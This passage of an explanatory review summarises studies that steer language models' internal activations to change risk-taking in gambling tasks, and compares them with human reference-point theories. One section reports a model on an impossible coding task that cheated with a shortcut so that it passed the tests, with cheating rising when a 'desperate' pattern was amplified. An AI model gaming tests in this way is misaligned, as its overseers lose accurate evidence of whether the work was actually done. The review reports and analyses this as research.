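Only the direction built from the model's own bets passed both tests. Adding it raised the bet by more than adding random directions did. Removing it cut the average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of the balance in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. The direction that predicted the bet had no clear effect in either model.

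Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that predicts risk differs from the one that controls the bet, but one of their own checks limits this conclusion. When they fitted the same prediction to Gemma's raw activations instead of the sparse features, the resulting direction did change the bet, from 3.4% of the balance at a strength of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They did not compare it with random directions, but the result suggests that the earlier direction failed to change the bet because it was fitted to sparse features, and that a direction found by predicting risk may still affect the choice.

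Gemma bet more when Lee and colleagues removed the direction that tracked its balance, so its current wealth seems to have restrained its betting. This is relevant to goals because the shortfall is the gap between the balance and the target, but the experiment did not test the effect of the shortfall.

### What the target changed inside Gemma

Next, Lee and colleagues added the behaviour-built direction to the same game situations under three prompts. Each unit raised Gemma's bet by 3.6 points under a prompt with neither a target request nor a reward instruction. The target request strengthened this effect to 4.7 points, and the reward instruction weakened it to 2.2 points.

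One possible explanation is that Gemma often stops when it has no target, which leaves fewer bets to enlarge. In a separate test of 50 decisions per prompt, it stopped 64% of the time without a target request and 6% of the time with one. But the reward instruction also encourages betting, so if this explanation were right, that instruction should have strengthened the effect too. On Llama, the effect was smaller with the target request than with the reward instruction, but the difference was unclear after Lee and colleagues excluded unreadable replies and the strongest dose.

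They also tried to transfer the target's effect directly, by copying Gemma's activations at layer 22 from a prompt with the target request into one without it. Gemma bet an average of 5.1% of its balance without the request and 21.6% with it. After the copying, the average bet was between 6.8% and 8.1%, too close to 5.1% to count as a change. This may be because later layers can attend to the sentence about the target, which the prompt without the request doesn't contain. The experiment did not show where in the model the target affects the bet.

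The direction built from behaviour had a slightly stronger effect after a loss than after a win, with a difference of 1.2 points per unit. This fits the idea that losses make a model more willing to gamble, but rounds that follow a loss may also differ from other rounds in ways besides the last result.

The directions transferred only partly between tasks. Lee and colleagues added a third game, a wheel with hidden odds, and predicted how directions from one game would affect the others. On Gemma, seven of their ten main predictions were correct, one short of the pass mark set in advance. All three failures involved the wheel, which Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time. On Llama, the directions built for the investment game and the wheel moved behaviour in those games the wrong way.

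Bet size is a poor substitute for a preference between gambles, which is what the goal hypothesis mainly concerns, as one of the correct predictions shows. Adding the direction for larger slot-machine bets made Gemma less likely to choose a risky option in the investment game. Betting more and choosing riskier options seem to depend on different directions.

Both models are also small by current standards. In the investment game, Gemma went bankrupt barely more often with a target than without one, so its internals can't explain why targets had such large effects on the closed models.

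### Steering choices between gambles

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), who had also trained the arithmetic model, studied choices between gambles directly. They gave Gemma-2-9B pairs of gambles with possible prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The gamble Gemma chose stayed for the next round, and a new one with random probabilities replaced the other. Across 3,000 choices, the gambles Gemma preferred appeared more often among the winners, which gave the researchers a map of its preferences.

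They then looked for a direction in Gemma's activations that matched this map. For comparison, they derived a second direction from the highest price Gemma would pay for each gamble, and a third from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety". They tested all three directions on four choices. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. The other two had losses in place of the gains.

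The word-based direction had little effect. The two directions based on Gemma's own answers made it choose the gamble more often when the researchers added them and less often when they subtracted them. The directions also affected how risky Gemma rated activities other than lotteries, such as bungee jumping.

This result shows that researchers can change a model's choices under risk by intervening on its internals, but it does not show that they changed its value function. The map reflected everything that made a gamble attractive to Gemma, including a high average payoff, so the direction may represent the gamble's overall attractiveness. The main measure of success also averaged over gains and losses, so it could not detect a change in diminishing sensitivity, which pushes choices about gains and choices about losses in opposite directions.

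Zhu and colleagues also compared Gemma's map with the patterns that two theories predict. In expected utility theory, lines connecting equally attractive gambles are straight and parallel. In prospect theory, they fan out because people distort probabilities. Gemma's map matched neither pattern. This mismatch is evidence against describing the model as a standard human-like chooser, but the comparison was visual and used only one set of prospect theory parameters. None of the gambles could lose money, so the map provides no evidence about risk seeking below a reference point.

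A later experiment suggests that such directions may be specific to a task. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of hitting a losing one, and in the other, how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. The models also answered two personality questionnaires.

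Directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, but kept only 7% of their effect when applied to the other task. Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations, but did not change behaviour in any of them. A model's questionnaire answers can therefore become bolder without its choices becoming bolder. This is another reason to be cautious about the phrases on winning back losses in Lee and colleagues' games.

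Directions built from instructions such as "take maximum risks" changed both behaviour and questionnaire answers, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as a tendency to choose larger quantities. The same problem could affect Lee and colleagues' direction, since a model that tends to write larger numbers will place larger bets. They compared it with random directions and with the balance, but not with a direction for large numbers.

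### Losses on paper and settled losses

The closest internal test of a moving reference point concerns the realization effect. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper, such as a fall in a share they still hold, and less once a transfer of money settles the loss. Alex Imas described this difference in 2016 to explain why losses had increased risk taking in some studies and reduced it in others. Later researchers found the effect in casino records, and found that it depends on gambles with a small chance of a large win.

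The usual explanation is that settling a loss moves the reference point. Suppose someone has lost $50 and can bet another $50 on a coin toss. While the loss is open, they measure outcomes from where they started. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters and no probability weighting, stopping is worth −70.4. The toss, which leaves them either even or down $100, is worth −64.7, so they take it. Once the loss is settled, they measure the same choice from their present position. Stopping is now worth 0 and the toss −19.5, so they decline.

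In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) first looked for this pattern in the answers of 25 models. The prompts described 11 situations, with gains and losses of different sizes that were either on paper or settled. Each model chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs for its next gambling session and rated its preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The final dataset had 54,450 responses.

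The models responded to the descriptions, but not as people do. They bet more after larger settled losses, whereas people take less risk after a settled loss. Large paper losses raised the bet, and small ones lowered it. The comparison between paper and settled losses is indirect, because Walsh and Barkett measured paper outcomes against breaking even and settled outcomes against a small settled loss. Comparing paper and settled losses of the same size would test the effect better.

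The researchers then examined activations inside Gemma 3 4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already closed, in settings such as budgets, casinos and academic projects. From 756 pairs, they calculated the average difference in activations at layer 18. The direction given by this difference correctly ordered the two prompts in 91% of another 756 pairs, in 81% of 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment choice, and in 35 of 40 pairs written by a different model.

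Gemma therefore represented whether an outcome was settled, but the strength of that representation did not predict its bets. Across all prompts, Gemma bet more when the representation was stronger, but this relationship almost disappeared after Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject and the amounts. Within matched pairs, the difference in strength had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in the bet and 0.00 with the difference in the risk rating.

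Steering along the direction did not control the bets either. Pushing the activations towards "settled" at a strength of 50 raised the average bet by 7 francs, and pushing them equally far towards "open" raised it by 12. If the direction controlled risk taking, these opposite pushes should have moved the bets in opposite directions. The median change was zero at every strength.

A further check makes this null result harder to interpret. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to classify each situation as settled or on paper while steering it with a similar direction. Steering strongly towards "settled" raised the share it classified as settled only from 14% to 20%, though these figures are rough because some prompts contained the instructions twice. If steering barely changed Gemma's answers to a direct question about the status of the loss, it may have been too weak to test whether that status affects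 the bet. Walsh and Barkett reply that weak steering should still produce small changes in opposite directions, but without confidence intervals it is hard to know whether they could have detected them.

Walsh and Barkett also steered only one layer, and only at the last token, whereas Lee and colleagues changed six layers at every token. The behavioural results pool many models, so they do not show whether Gemma 3 4B bets differently after paper losses than after settled ones. If it doesn't, steering would have no existing effect to strengthen or reverse.

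Together with the other experiments, this one suggests a trade-off between using a direction with a clear meaning and using one that affects the model's choices. Walsh and Barkett chose a direction for its meaning, and it did not change the bets. Directions built from a model's own choices do change them, but they may reflect anything that precedes a bold choice. A test of the goal hypothesis needs a direction with both properties.

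### Pain, pleasure and desperation

Two other experiments come closer to valuation, though neither involved gambles. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to pick 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. Some prompts said that picking 3 would cause pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure. The pain and pleasure prompts could be told apart in Gemma's activations from the first layers onward, and steering along the direction that separated them changed how strongly Gemma favoured 2 over 3. However, because pain was always tied to 3 and pleasure to 2, that direction may partly reflect which number the prompt singled out.

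Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes similar work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then found a pattern of activations for each emotion. During a coding task with impossible requirements, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once a shortcut passed the tests. Amplifying this pattern increased cheating, while amplifying the "calm" pattern reduced it.

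This resembles a person taking desperate measures after missing a target, but it doesn't test choice between gambles, because the model was failing at a task and had no sure amount to compare with a risky one. Cheating was also the only way to pass all the tests, so a model with a threshold objective would have a reason to cheat even if repeated failure hadn't changed its preferences. Anthropic adds that these patterns don't show whether the model feels anything.

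### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured an internal reference point that moves with an assigned goal. Researchers could begin by looking for a direction in a model's activations that represents the shortfall, meaning the gap between the current balance and the goal. This direction should give the same reading for a balance of $100 and a goal of $140 as for a balance of $160 and a goal of $200, because both are $40 short. A direction that represents only the balance or only the goal should give different readings.

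Finding that direction and steering along it would not settle the main dispute, because an agent with a threshold objective also needs to track how far it is from the target. Researchers would have to measure how the model values separate outcomes. For a person with $100, the 1992 parameters make the step from $120 to $140 worth 0.84 times as much as the step from $100 to $120 when there is no goal, and 1.19 times as much when the goal is $140. An expected-value maximiser would value the two steps equally in both cases, and a threshold agent with a goal of $140 would give the step from $100 to $120 no value.

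Researchers could then test whether the representation of the goal drives the choice by giving a model two prompts that differ only in whether the goal is $140 or $200, and copying the activations for the goal from the $200 prompt into the $140 prompt. In the choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of $40, this should slightly lower a reference-dependent agent's switching point and halve a threshold agent's. Both prompts would contain a sentence about a goal, which would avoid one possible reason that Lee and colleagues failed to transfer the effect of a target.
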